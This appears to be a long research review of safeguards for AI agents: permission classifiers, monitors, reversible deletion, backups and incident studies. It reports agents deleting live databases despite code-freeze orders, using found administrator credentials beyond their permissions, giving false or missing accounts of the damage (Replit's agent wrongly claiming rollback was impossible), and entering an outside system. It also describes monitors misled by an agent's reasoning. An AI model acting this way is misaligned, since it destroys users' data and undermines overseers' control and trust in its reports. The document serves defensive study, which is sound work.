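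Later tests, which used different actions, gave lower miss rates. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, hidden instructions failed in all 720 attempts against Claude models running auto mode. This is weak evidence about the monitor, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without the monitor.

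Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that overstepped. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier, mainly because they were edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

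Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload and see no contradiction. Still, if all ten harmful actions in the table's middle row were of this kind, about eight would get through. Leaving project edits unchecked makes sense for source code that someone will review before use, but less sense for a settings file that changes a running service as soon as the agent saves it. A deployer needs error rates measured on its own work, including its vaguest requests.

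### Ten thousand findings and 23 useful ones

Boston and colleagues studied how a monitor's findings affect the people who receive them. They created 120 sets of accounting documents for fictional manufacturers, then made a faulty version of 100 of them by planting one error in each, such as a wrong total. An agent system processed the 120 clean sets and 100 faulty versions in 220 runs, and monitors then reviewed the records.

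The researchers chose an immature system with known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents received nothing to compare. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, or about 48 per run. Fixed rules sent 243 of these (2.3%) to people and left the rest to automated tracking.

That reduction is less successful than it looks, because 220 of the 243 findings resulted from what Boston and colleagues acknowledge was a fault in their simulator. The test software had counted hidden system files as documents, so one monitor reported missing documents once per run. The other 23 findings all came from a monitor that compared each run with the others. Of the findings that people never saw, 10,057 came from the monitor that detected the invoice problem.

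The monitors fired the same way whether or not a set contained a planted error, so their more than 10,000 findings did not show which accounts were wrong. The researchers conclude that a team should start monitoring early but expect to find broken connections first, and repair those before relying on monitors to catch individual mistakes. A team could also group identical findings, so that one defect creates one task instead of thousands.

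Findings were routed by severity, which depended on which monitor raised them, so a serious error would never reach a person if only a low-severity monitor noticed it. The test couldn't expose this weakness. The results also come from one simulated system with unusually uniform defects, and a mature system might produce far fewer findings. But a low number of alarms is a poor measure of a monitor unless someone also checks what it filtered out.

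### When the monitor believes the agent

A monitor is often a model similar to the agent, sometimes from the same developer, so both may make the same mistake. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. Anthropic gave the transcript to its reviewing monitor, which accepted this reasoning and flagged only about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%.

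Auto mode's designers had anticipated this problem when they withheld the agent's explanations from the classifier. But a monitor that can't see the agent's reasoning can miss harm. In another of the incidents, the reviewing monitor noticed the harm only because the model's reasoning had identified it. It is better to use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that judges only the actions, and to investigate if either flags a problem. Their errors will still overlap if they run on similar models.

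Monitors can also fail when someone deliberately attacks them. An outside tester spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

A correct alarm may achieve nothing if the person who receives it dismisses it. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the simulated tasks it trains its models on. It found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than its reviewers could deal with the flagged ones.

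The error-rate table suggests how such a habit could form. When five alarms in six are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one is right most of the time. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise. Reducing the number of records to review also helps, provided the filters don't remove the important ones. For Anthropic's internal agents, filters leave about 50 records a week, few enough for specialists to read carefully.

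Companies that rely on auto mode still restrict it where a missed action could do serious harm. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the engineer Evan Magnussen configured it not to approve messages to other people. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. Before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, the classifier now also receives the project's current state, so it can take into account whether the work exists elsewhere.

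## The case for making damage reversible

A fourth group of engineers assumes some harmful actions will get past every check, so they care most about whether someone can undo the damage. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a design for safer agents, says a check can fail because the attack is new, the program that screens actions has an unknown flaw, or an action is ambiguous enough to pass. Its design therefore saves the system's state before any destructive action.

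Recovery works even if nobody recognises the harmful action beforehand, unlike the other kinds of protection. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user can approve forty-seven steps and still not know where they lead. A good backup works whether the agent destroyed the data in one step or forty-seven, and whether the cause was an attack, a misunderstanding or a bug. It also lets a company interrupt its agents less often, because fewer of their mistakes are permanent.

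A backup is only useful if the agent can't delete it too. Kaya and colleagues compare three incidents, at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, in which an agent deleted a live database and its instructions failed to prevent the deletion. In all three, the data was restored from a layer the agent could not reach.

### Ways to postpone the point of no return

Delayed deletion marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed period. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes what happens when someone deletes a storage volume from the cloud provider's dashboard. The system checks that the user is an administrator, sets a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the data from the disk, and the customer can no longer undo the deletion.

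Abdelwahab's simplified code deletes the volume immediately if the caller doesn't ask for a delay or if the request doesn't identify the user. A later signal can also end the delay early. An agent that can use any of these routes can get around the delay, as PocketOS's agent did when it bypassed the dashboard.

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Replit's coding platform takes snapshots at milestones in the agent's work that include the code, the files, the conversation and any connected databases. Rewinding only the conversation would not be enough, because removing turns from a chat undoes neither a change to a file nor a request the agent has already sent (*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). Snapshots are quick to take and restore, but they are often stored alongside the data they protect, so one command can delete both.

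A separately held backup avoids that problem because deleting it takes a different credential, and preferably a different account. But a backup contains only what existed when it was made, so a shop that restores last night's backup at 5 p.m. loses the day's orders.

A change log records every change to the database in order. The shop can restore the backup and replay the log up to the moment before the mistake, which recovers nearly all of the day's orders. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can do this, but only if an administrator has turned on log archiving beforehand.

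Staged release holds a change until someone releases it. In Railway's dashboard, for example, a user can add a service, remove a database and change a setting, then review all three together and discard any of them before they take effect. This is one of the few methods that can help with messages, which can't be withdrawn once they reach the recipient. Holding an email in an outbox for ten minutes gives the sender that long to withdraw it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which holding an agent's external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

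### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, spent nine days creating an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent deleted the live database. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin hadn't realised that the development version and the live app shared one database.

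When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his next post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its false statement could have come from ignorance or deceit. SaaStr writes that the statement nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged it had he known what he knows now.

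A company therefore needs to know, before an incident, which copies exist and how to restore them. In a one-page record like the refund shop's, the entry on reversibility could list the copy, the person who can restore it and the steps.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded within days. The company began separating development databases from live ones and confining the agent to development by default. It also gave the agent access to the documentation. In September 2026, Replit introduced scheduled backups for live databases, which create one restore point a day (Replit, 2026). Users have to turn them on and choose how long to keep the copies. Restoring the wrong copy can also do damage, so Replit makes the user type "restore" first and keeps the replaced data, which users can recover only with help from Replit's support staff.

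### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on Alexey Grigorev's blog alexeyondata, describes how he lost the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, along with its snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Anthropic's Claude Code. He managed his AWS resources with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

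Grigorev's state file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building a duplicate set. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across so that Claude could compare the two sets. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

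The agent then proposed using `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent run it. At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the command deleted everything in the old state file, including the database, the network and the servers. It also instructed AWS to delete the automated snapshots.

Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Within an hour, AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and one table came back with 1,943,200 rows.

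Grigorev had assumed he had backups, but he had never fully tested restoring one. He now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that it works. The job then stops the new database but keeps it for a day as a spare. He also enabled deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he admits someone can still switch it off from the command line. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands.

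The recoveries at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both depended on a copy that the provider held and the customer couldn't see, and other companies shouldn't count on having one. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and that the show can't air.

### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

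Incidents that reach the news can't show how often recovery works. Kaya and colleagues tested this directly in their November 2026 database study. They counted data as permanently lost only if the database's own recovery tools could not restore it. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and decision rules before the main experiment.

In one part, which involved no AI, the researchers scripted 22 mistakes, such as deleting a table, changing every row or running a clean-up meant for test data on live data. They ran the scripts on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, with and without the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes. With unrestricted accounts and no backup, protected rows were permanently lost in 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of mistake and database, while none were permanently lost with the backup.

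This confirms that the documented instructions work, but the conditions were ideal. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, and no customer placed an order in between. They also found that on MySQL and MariaDB, a new administrator account created by a mistake survived the restore, because the backup covered only the application's data. A company might miss this, and an intruder who had attacked through an agent might still be able to log in after the restore.

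### Agents on nine databases

In the other part, six small open-weight models worked on nine databases in 9,468 trials. The researchers gave them ordinary requests that contained a hazard, such as freeing disk space immediately because the disk was 95% full. Every fiftieth record in the live data was under a legal hold, and a trial counted as a permanent loss if any of these records was still missing or wrongly altered after recovery. The researchers prepared no backups for this part, so only each database's default settings could help recover data.

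The table covers the four main models on twelve core tasks. Each column includes 432 trials per database, except that the two middle columns include 431 for ClickHouse because the researchers could not reproduce one trial exactly.

| Database | Trials with loss before recovery | Trials with permanent loss | Permanent loss that included original records | Permanent loss with a restricted account |
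|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 | 0 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 | 30 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 | 16 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 | 22 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 | Has no accounts |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 | 1 |

Of the databases in the study, ClickHouse had the most losses before recovery and Cassandra the fourth most, but these two had the fewest permanent losses. Default settings alone made the difference, since the agents were no more careful on these databases. Cassandra's automatic snapshots saved its data, and ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds. This is the study's best evidence for making damage reversible.

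Cassandra's perfect result calls for caution. The researchers added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results, and they tried to restore the data only seconds after replaying the agents' commands. Someone who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table after ten minutes would have been too late to restore it.

The main caveat is that in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, agents destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. Of these, 154 came from a task in which the prompt told the agent to remove everything except five named tables. The copy wasn't among the five, so the agent was following its instructions literally. In the other 61, agents dropped the copy to free disk space. Counting only original records, the rate of permanent loss for MySQL falls from 15% to 7%, and Valkey has the highest rate at 11%. Losing a backup still matters, because the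 company may need it after a later mistake.

MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers in the study cleared it before each trial, so it couldn't help with recovery. On a real server with a complete log, an administrator might have recovered more.

The rates are also less precise than they would be with 432 independent trials, because the trials repeated the same twelve tasks and repeats of a task usually ended the same way. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for MySQL's 15% runs from about 7% to 25%. Results varied as much between models (from 3.0% to 16.8%) as between databases, so the study doesn't show that the choice of database matters more than the choice of model. It also tested none of the leading commercial models.

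### Restricted accounts and hidden credentials

Restricted accounts reduced permanent loss on six of the eight databases that have accounts. When the researchers treated repeated runs of a task as one observation, the improvement was clear only on Valkey and Kafka, where the restrictions blocked the commands that had caused most of the loss. But in 8 of 36 trials of the disk-space task on MySQL, the agent was blocked from emptying or dropping a table and deleted rows from it instead.

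Agents used the planted administrator credential in 24 trials. In 18 of these, they used it to make a requested change to a table's structure that their own account couldn't make. Two of the 24 ended in permanent loss. In one, the agent deleted a whole MongoDB database, and in the other it deleted the backup copy on OpenSearch. A backup is therefore out of the agent's reach only if no credential the agent might find gives permission to delete it.

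Agents' reports of the damage were sometimes missing or wrong, and the researchers advise against relying on them to decide what to restore. An administrator should instead compare the database with a known-good copy, which also reveals changes the agent never mentioned.

The researchers funded the study themselves and disclosed their interest as makers of a database tool. They published their trial records and code, so others can check the counts. But no person independently checked the program that scored the trials, and the researchers found errors in some of its secondary measures. Those errors didn't affect the main measure, which compares the data before and after each trial.

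### Payments, messages and disclosures

A backup can restore only what the company controls. *Parallax* concedes that restoring a system doesn't recall a sent email or reverse a request to another company's service, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) says payments often have "no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own the affected record.

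Engineers try to offset such effects with a second action, which they call compensation. For example, if an agent books the wrong hotel, it can cancel the booking. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that combines both methods. The system takes snapshots of the agent's local files and programs, and it records an action for each change on a remote service that would reverse it. To roll back, it restores the snapshot and runs the recorded actions.

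Compensation rarely restores everything. A cancelled booking may carry a fee, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the offsetting action can fail. Software may also misjudge what needs reversing. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a system that works backwards through a log of the agent's tool calls and looks up a reversing action for each. If it can't find one, it assumes the tool had no side effects. This default is dangerous because tools with permanent effects, such as those that send email, also have no reversing action.

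A safer default would be to treat a tool as irreversible until someone shows otherwise. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared format for declaring how far each tool call can be undone, with explicit treatment of disclosure. The Model Context Protocol already lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, but its specification includes a warning not to trust these labels unless the provider is trustworthy.

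Restoring the agent can also cause new harm. Suppose the refund shop returns its agent to a snapshot from just before it paid a $200 refund. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how a restored agent can word its request slightly differently, so that the receiving service treats it as new. One remedy is to keep a log of irreversible effects that the restore doesn't alter, and have the software check it before any retry. If a connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the software should check with the payment service before trying again.

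Rolling back may not even fully clear the agent's own state. The server that runs a model can save time by keeping intermediate results from text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that results left over from abandoned work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. The problem should mainly affect servers that keep a session open across the rollback.

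Disclosure is the hardest harm to offset. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make a recipient forget a customer's medical complaint. It can at least find out who needs to be told. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records used to justify it. If the supplier's new bank details turn out to be false, the company can trace every payment based on them.

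Recovery also takes time, and the delay affects customers too. DataTalks.Club's students had no course platform for a day. Huang cites a 13-hour AWS outage that began when Amazon's coding agent decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment. A business that can't operate for 13 hours may lose customers even if it gets all its data back.

### An example with a 48-hour delay

The following accounting firm is invented. It stores last year's client records on a volume with a 48-hour deletion delay. Staff seldom open these records, so nothing visibly breaks if an agent deletes the volume. The system emails the administrators, who work from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday. After reading the email, they need up to an hour to find out what happened and cancel the deletion. The firm keeps its data only if

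time to notice + time to respond ≤ 48 hours

| The agent deletes the volume | The delay ends | An administrator is ready to cancel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | Thursday, 6 p.m. | Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Saved, with 32 hours left |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Sunday, 6 p.m. | Monday, 10 a.m. | Lost 16 hours earlier |
| Saturday, noon | Monday, noon | Monday, 10 a.m. | Saved, with 2 hours left |

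The firm loses the records if the agent deletes them between 5 p.m. on Friday and 10 a.m. on Saturday. That is 17 of the week's 168 hours, so if a deletion is equally likely at any hour, about one in ten deletions will be permanent. A 72-hour delay before deletions become permanent would cover an ordinary weekend. If Monday is a public holiday, the firm needs an 89-hour delay or someone to read the alerts at weekends.

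These figures apply only if the agent can't shorten the delay or delete the warning email. An agent with access to the administrators' inbox might archive the warning while tidying up, and then nobody would know that the 48 hours had started.

The delay also does nothing if the agent alters the records instead of deleting them, and the system sends no warning because nothing has been deleted. The firm then has to rely on its backups. If it makes one every night and keeps each for seven days, an error that staff discover after nine days will be in every copy. Keeping a monthly backup for a year would give the firm much longer to notice, but the firm would also be storing client data that it may have promised to erase.

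## Can the worst action be foreseen?

People can back up data without predicting what will delete it. Enforced limits and approval gates require more foresight, because somebody has to decide in advance which operations to refuse and which to send to a person. Refusing everything by default makes that job smaller, but the designers still have to know what the permitted operations can do together. Supporters of monitoring and recovery expect any list of operations to refuse or review to have gaps. How a deployer should divide its effort among the four kinds of protection therefore depends partly on how complete that list can be.

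### Tasks, operations and outcomes

Huang explains that gaps are likely because people authorise a task, usually in a sentence of ordinary language, while software authorises operations, such as running a command or changing a record. Harm appears in the outcomes, and usually nothing checks whether the operations taken together are what the person meant, so a series of approved operations can lead to an outcome that nobody approved.

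In OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent tries to renew a document-signing subscription. This payment illustrates all three levels. The agent's task is to process approved invoices. The operation is a payment to a permitted vendor within the limit, so the payment service allows it. The outcome is a new legal commitment. A team listing dangerous payments would probably have included unknown vendors and large sums, but it would have caught the renewal only if it had realised that an ordinary payment can also extend a contract.

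OpenAI's answer is to tie the agent's authority to its task and have someone else approve any new commitment. For example, the payment service could require an approved invoice for every payment. The renewal has none, so the service would refuse it even if nobody had thought about renewals. Listing what a task needs is often easier than listing everything that could go wrong, but this list can have gaps too. If the agent can log in to the vendor's website and click "renew", the company may have a new contract before any payment reaches the service.

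Some of Huang's real cases fit the argument less well. At Replit and in Summer Yue's mailbox, each agent broke an explicit instruction, and an enforced gate on deletion would have stopped it. A better example is the outage at Amazon, where engineers had authorised the company's agent, Kiro, to help with code, but nobody had authorised it to decide to fix a problem by deleting and recreating a live environment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, add that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off such changes.

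Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss an agent's influence over other programs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends asking whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. It says most deployments can't yet give a satisfactory answer. A team could test all 190 pairs of tools for an agent with 20 tools, but there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, even ignoring what each call contains.

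Huang wants checks on outcomes, and cites a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if software can verify the result. By that standard, someone who can't specify the outcome has given the agent permission to act without defining its task. The rule would exclude many jobs that people want agents to do, such as tidying a mailbox. It also wouldn't rule out side effects, because the invoice agent could process every invoice correctly and still renew the subscription.

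### What past incidents reveal

A team writing a list can at least consult past failures. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports of agent-related events, merged duplicates and kept 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. For each event, they noted whether somebody suffered consequences or a researcher had only demonstrated that harm was possible.

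In 92 of the records, the failure involved no attacker, and 87 of those failures had real consequences. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. Only 38 of the 92 involved generative AI that took the action itself, and most of the others involved autonomous physical machines. Those 38 cases are still enough to show that a list of attacks would leave out an important kind of failure.

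Kumar and colleagues then examined InjecAgent, an established set of 1,054 tests for prompt injection. By their mapping, the tests cover workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents, which are three of the registry's twelve surfaces (the kinds of system or component where an incident occurred). Every test contains an attacker's instruction because InjecAgent was designed to test injection. A company that relied on it alone would therefore not have tested for any failure that occurs without an attacker. To do that, testers would have to vary the workload, the permissions or the state of the system.

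The registry's percentages can't be read as failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed safely. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm, but that share depends partly on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site would raise the share to 31%, although the agents would be no more dangerous.

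Comparing levels of autonomy is equally misleading. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that needed a person's approval. This gap is weak evidence for approval gates, because 23 of the 25 records with approval came from people who had reported a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and such records rarely involve harm. The other two both involved harm. News reports also seldom cover controls that work. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and classify incidents.

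### How failures change with autonomy

Wang and colleagues' collection offers more support for lists. They sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 types of failure between people and agents, and an incident could belong to several types. They also recorded how autonomous the agent was when it failed. In 453 incidents autonomy was low, meaning a person took part at each step. In the other 242, the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or watched.

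All 12 types occurred at both levels, but they took different forms. The table shows six of them.

| Type of failure | Incidents at low / high autonomy | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds the request | 170 / 91 | Asked for a more professional headshot, an image tool lightened an Asian student's skin | Asked to find cheap eggs, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen for about $31 |
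| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 / 38 | A consultancy's report to the Australian government contained invented references | A coding agent reversed the logic of an access check, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw |
| Nobody has time to intervene | 6 / 54 | A phone alert named a darts champion before the final | An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds |
| Nobody can repair the harm | 22 / 20 | A false accusation against a journalist returned three days after its removal | Asked to clear one project's cache, Google's Antigravity deleted a whole drive partition |
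| Old permissions spread to new uses | 16 / 28 | Microsoft Copilot showed content from code repositories that their owners had since made private | Kiro used an engineer's elevated access |
| People become dependent on the agent | 49 / 5 | A teenager formed an intense attachment to a chatbot | A driver stopped supervising Tesla's Autopilot |

As agents gain autonomy, their errors shift from wrong answers that someone could reject to actions that have already taken effect. Those actions may also affect people who never used the agent. The clearest difference is in how much time people have to intervene. High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the collection but 90% of the cases in which nobody had time to stop the harm. These counts cover publicised incidents, so they don't show how often each failure happens in use. But an agent that completes more steps before consulting anyone leaves people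 fewer chances to intervene.

The types stayed the same, which is encouraging for someone writing a list. The researchers also checked 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing types. This is a small test of the types on cases that hadn't shaped them, although the same team judged the fit.

The categories are broad, however. A team that writes "the agent may exceed the request" has only loosely foreseen the egg purchase, and still has to work out that an agent with a shopping account and a saved card can place an order when asked only about prices. Wang and colleagues suggest going through the 12 types for each planned deployment and asking what people could see, stop and undo. A list written for an assistant that only reports prices needs revision before the assistant is given the ability to buy anything.

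Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their incidents involved low autonomy, which partly explains why the high-autonomy ones fit the existing categories. A collection made up mostly of incidents with autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The incidents also span ten years and include voice assistants and chatbots, so some of the differences between incidents may come from newer technology rather than autonomy. The collection is mostly missing failures that nobody noticed or that companies kept private.

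### Capping effects without predicting causes

People who favour enforced limits can reasonably reply that they don't need to predict every path to a harmful effect if there are only a few such effects and a control caps each one where it occurs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects that some customers will lie or make threats and that the employee will sometimes believe them, so its systems limit how much each customer can receive, whatever the customer says.

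Research on other kinds of failure supports this approach. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one long-running agent system, argues that the events that trigger failures are unlimited, but the design flaws that spread or hide an error are finite and engineers can fix them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also works backwards from the harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) starts from 18 hazards and turns each one into a constraint. For example, "the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders" becomes a rule that it must not do so. Engineers then have to find a place to enforce the rule.

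The reply works only if the list of effects is short. OpenAI describes the material that could mislead its browser agent, Atlas, as "effectively unbounded", and says the agent can do much of what its user can do in a browser. The possible effects include sending money, forwarding email and deleting files. A deployer can't limit them all without first restricting what the agent can access. The reply also works better for some effects than for others.

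Caps on payments work well because money is easy to count and a company can send all its payments through one service. In the refund shop, the daily loss stops at $10,000 whether the agent misread an error message or obeyed a dishonest customer. But a cap doesn't limit other obligations. The subscription renewal might cost very little and still commit the company to terms that nobody reviewed. A cap also misses payments made outside that service. Operator charged the eggs to its user's card through the grocery service Instacart, so a limit in an employer's payment system would have had no effect.

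Caps and delays on deletion work where one service controls the data and applies the same limits to every way of deleting it. Now that Railway's 48-hour delay also covers its API, Railway doesn't have to predict which credential an agent will find or why it will use it. On a personal computer, there may be no such service between the agent and the disk. Antigravity used a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A delay on deletion also doesn't help if the agent overwrites a record, so the team has to treat overwriting as a separate effect.

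**Disclosure** is the hardest effect to cap, because information can leave in many forms. OpenAI has added a check to ChatGPT that looks for links that would pass information from a conversation to a third party. If the check finds one that ChatGPT is about to open, ChatGPT either asks the user or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, and the check is for cases where it doesn't.

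A cap can sometimes limit disclosures that build up. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model a calendar task in which each action was permissible but too many disclosures would exceed the user's consent. The model exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it still did so in 20 of another 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked nothing in 120 control runs where the agent behaved properly. Another model never exceeded the user's consent, even without a guard.

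But no limit on quantity stops an agent from leaking information through its choices. Suppose an assistant may tell people when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers 10 o'clock if her other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock if it is a confidential job interview. Both times are free, and offering either would be harmless if the reason did not affect the choice. Because it does, the time offered can reveal the reason.

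Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a comparison between two runs. If the task and the information the agent may use are the same in both, the agent must disclose the same things in both. A single run can't break this rule because it is always consistent with itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't detect any violation. In the researchers' tests, eight of nine language models approved every step in all 30 trials when they saw one run at a time, but eight of the nine flagged the problem every time when they saw both runs together.

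The proof shows that a deployer can't rely on inspecting each message. It doesn't show that agents often leak in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't do so in 80 trials. The surest remedy is to generate the message from the permitted information alone, for example by giving the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy times. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise proposes controlling how information flows between tools, so that unsafe flows can't occur. But the harness often puts each tool's output into the model's working text, where it can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

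### Comparing lists with later incidents

Deployers could measure how well they foresee harm by writing their lists before deployment and comparing them with what happens later. Hospitals have done something similar with failure mode and effects analysis.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe a UK cancer centre where seven staff spent about 30 hours listing 36 ways in which lung radiotherapy could go wrong. Of 38 incidents reported over two years, the staff had missed 13 (34%). Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a similar study by Yang and colleagues in which 13 of 33 incidents (39%) were not on the list. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams assess the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 incidents on file, the teams had missed nine (41%).

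Seven of the nine incidents missed in the antibiotics study were omitted doses, the type that staff had reported most often. In the radiotherapy study, most of the missed incidents were delays or scheduling problems. Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had concentrated on wrong actions and paid less attention to things that staff failed to do. A team assessing an agent could easily do the same, for example by listing the records the agent could delete but forgetting that it could also fail to pass on an urgent complaint.

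The missed radiotherapy incidents were mild, and none of the 38 caused reported harm. People may foresee the worst outcomes better than minor ones, but the studies can't confirm this because they included no severe incidents. The studies may also make the teams' lists look more complete than they would have been beforehand, since the incidents had already happened when the teams met and some members could have known about them. Hospital procedures are also more predictable than an agent that chooses its own steps. *When Errors Become Narratives* examines an agent system whose existing audit had predicted none of 15 incidents.

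A fair test for agents would start with a dated copy of each deployer's list. After a year, outsiders would compare every incident and near miss with that list and sort them as follows.

| What the list contained | What a large share would suggest |
|---|---|
| The harmful effect and the path to it | Teams can foresee most failures, so limits and gates can do much of the work |
| The effect but not the path | Teams should cap effects where they occur and spend less time predicting causes |
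| Neither | Teams need to rely more on monitoring and recovery |

PocketOS could have listed the loss of its live database as a risk without predicting that an agent would find a token in an unrelated file. That incident would support limiting the effects an agent can have. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a police website, under instructions that didn't rule out submitting forms. That case more likely belongs in the last row.

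The outsiders would have to decide beforehand how specific each entry on the list must be, because "the agent causes harm" would match every incident. They should also report the results by severity, since a list that misses 40% of minor errors may still be good enough for setting limits, while missing even one ruinous outcome could make it inadequate.

Public records can't replace this test. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a control worked. The two repositories that Wang and colleagues used don't record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Deployers have the best access to this information. They would have to log successful runs as well as failures to show how often a listed danger occurs.

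## Who notices a failure first?

An unforeseen failure may still do little harm if the people responsible learn of it quickly. People who favour monitoring expect software or staff to report failures in time, while those who favour enforced limits or recovery expect to learn of many failures late, often from someone the failure has already harmed.

### Eight cases from 2026

The dates of several incidents are precise enough for a rough comparison.

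| Date of the action | What the agent did | First to notice | Delay | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside organisation's system during a test | Anthropic, in August | About seven months | Exceeded |
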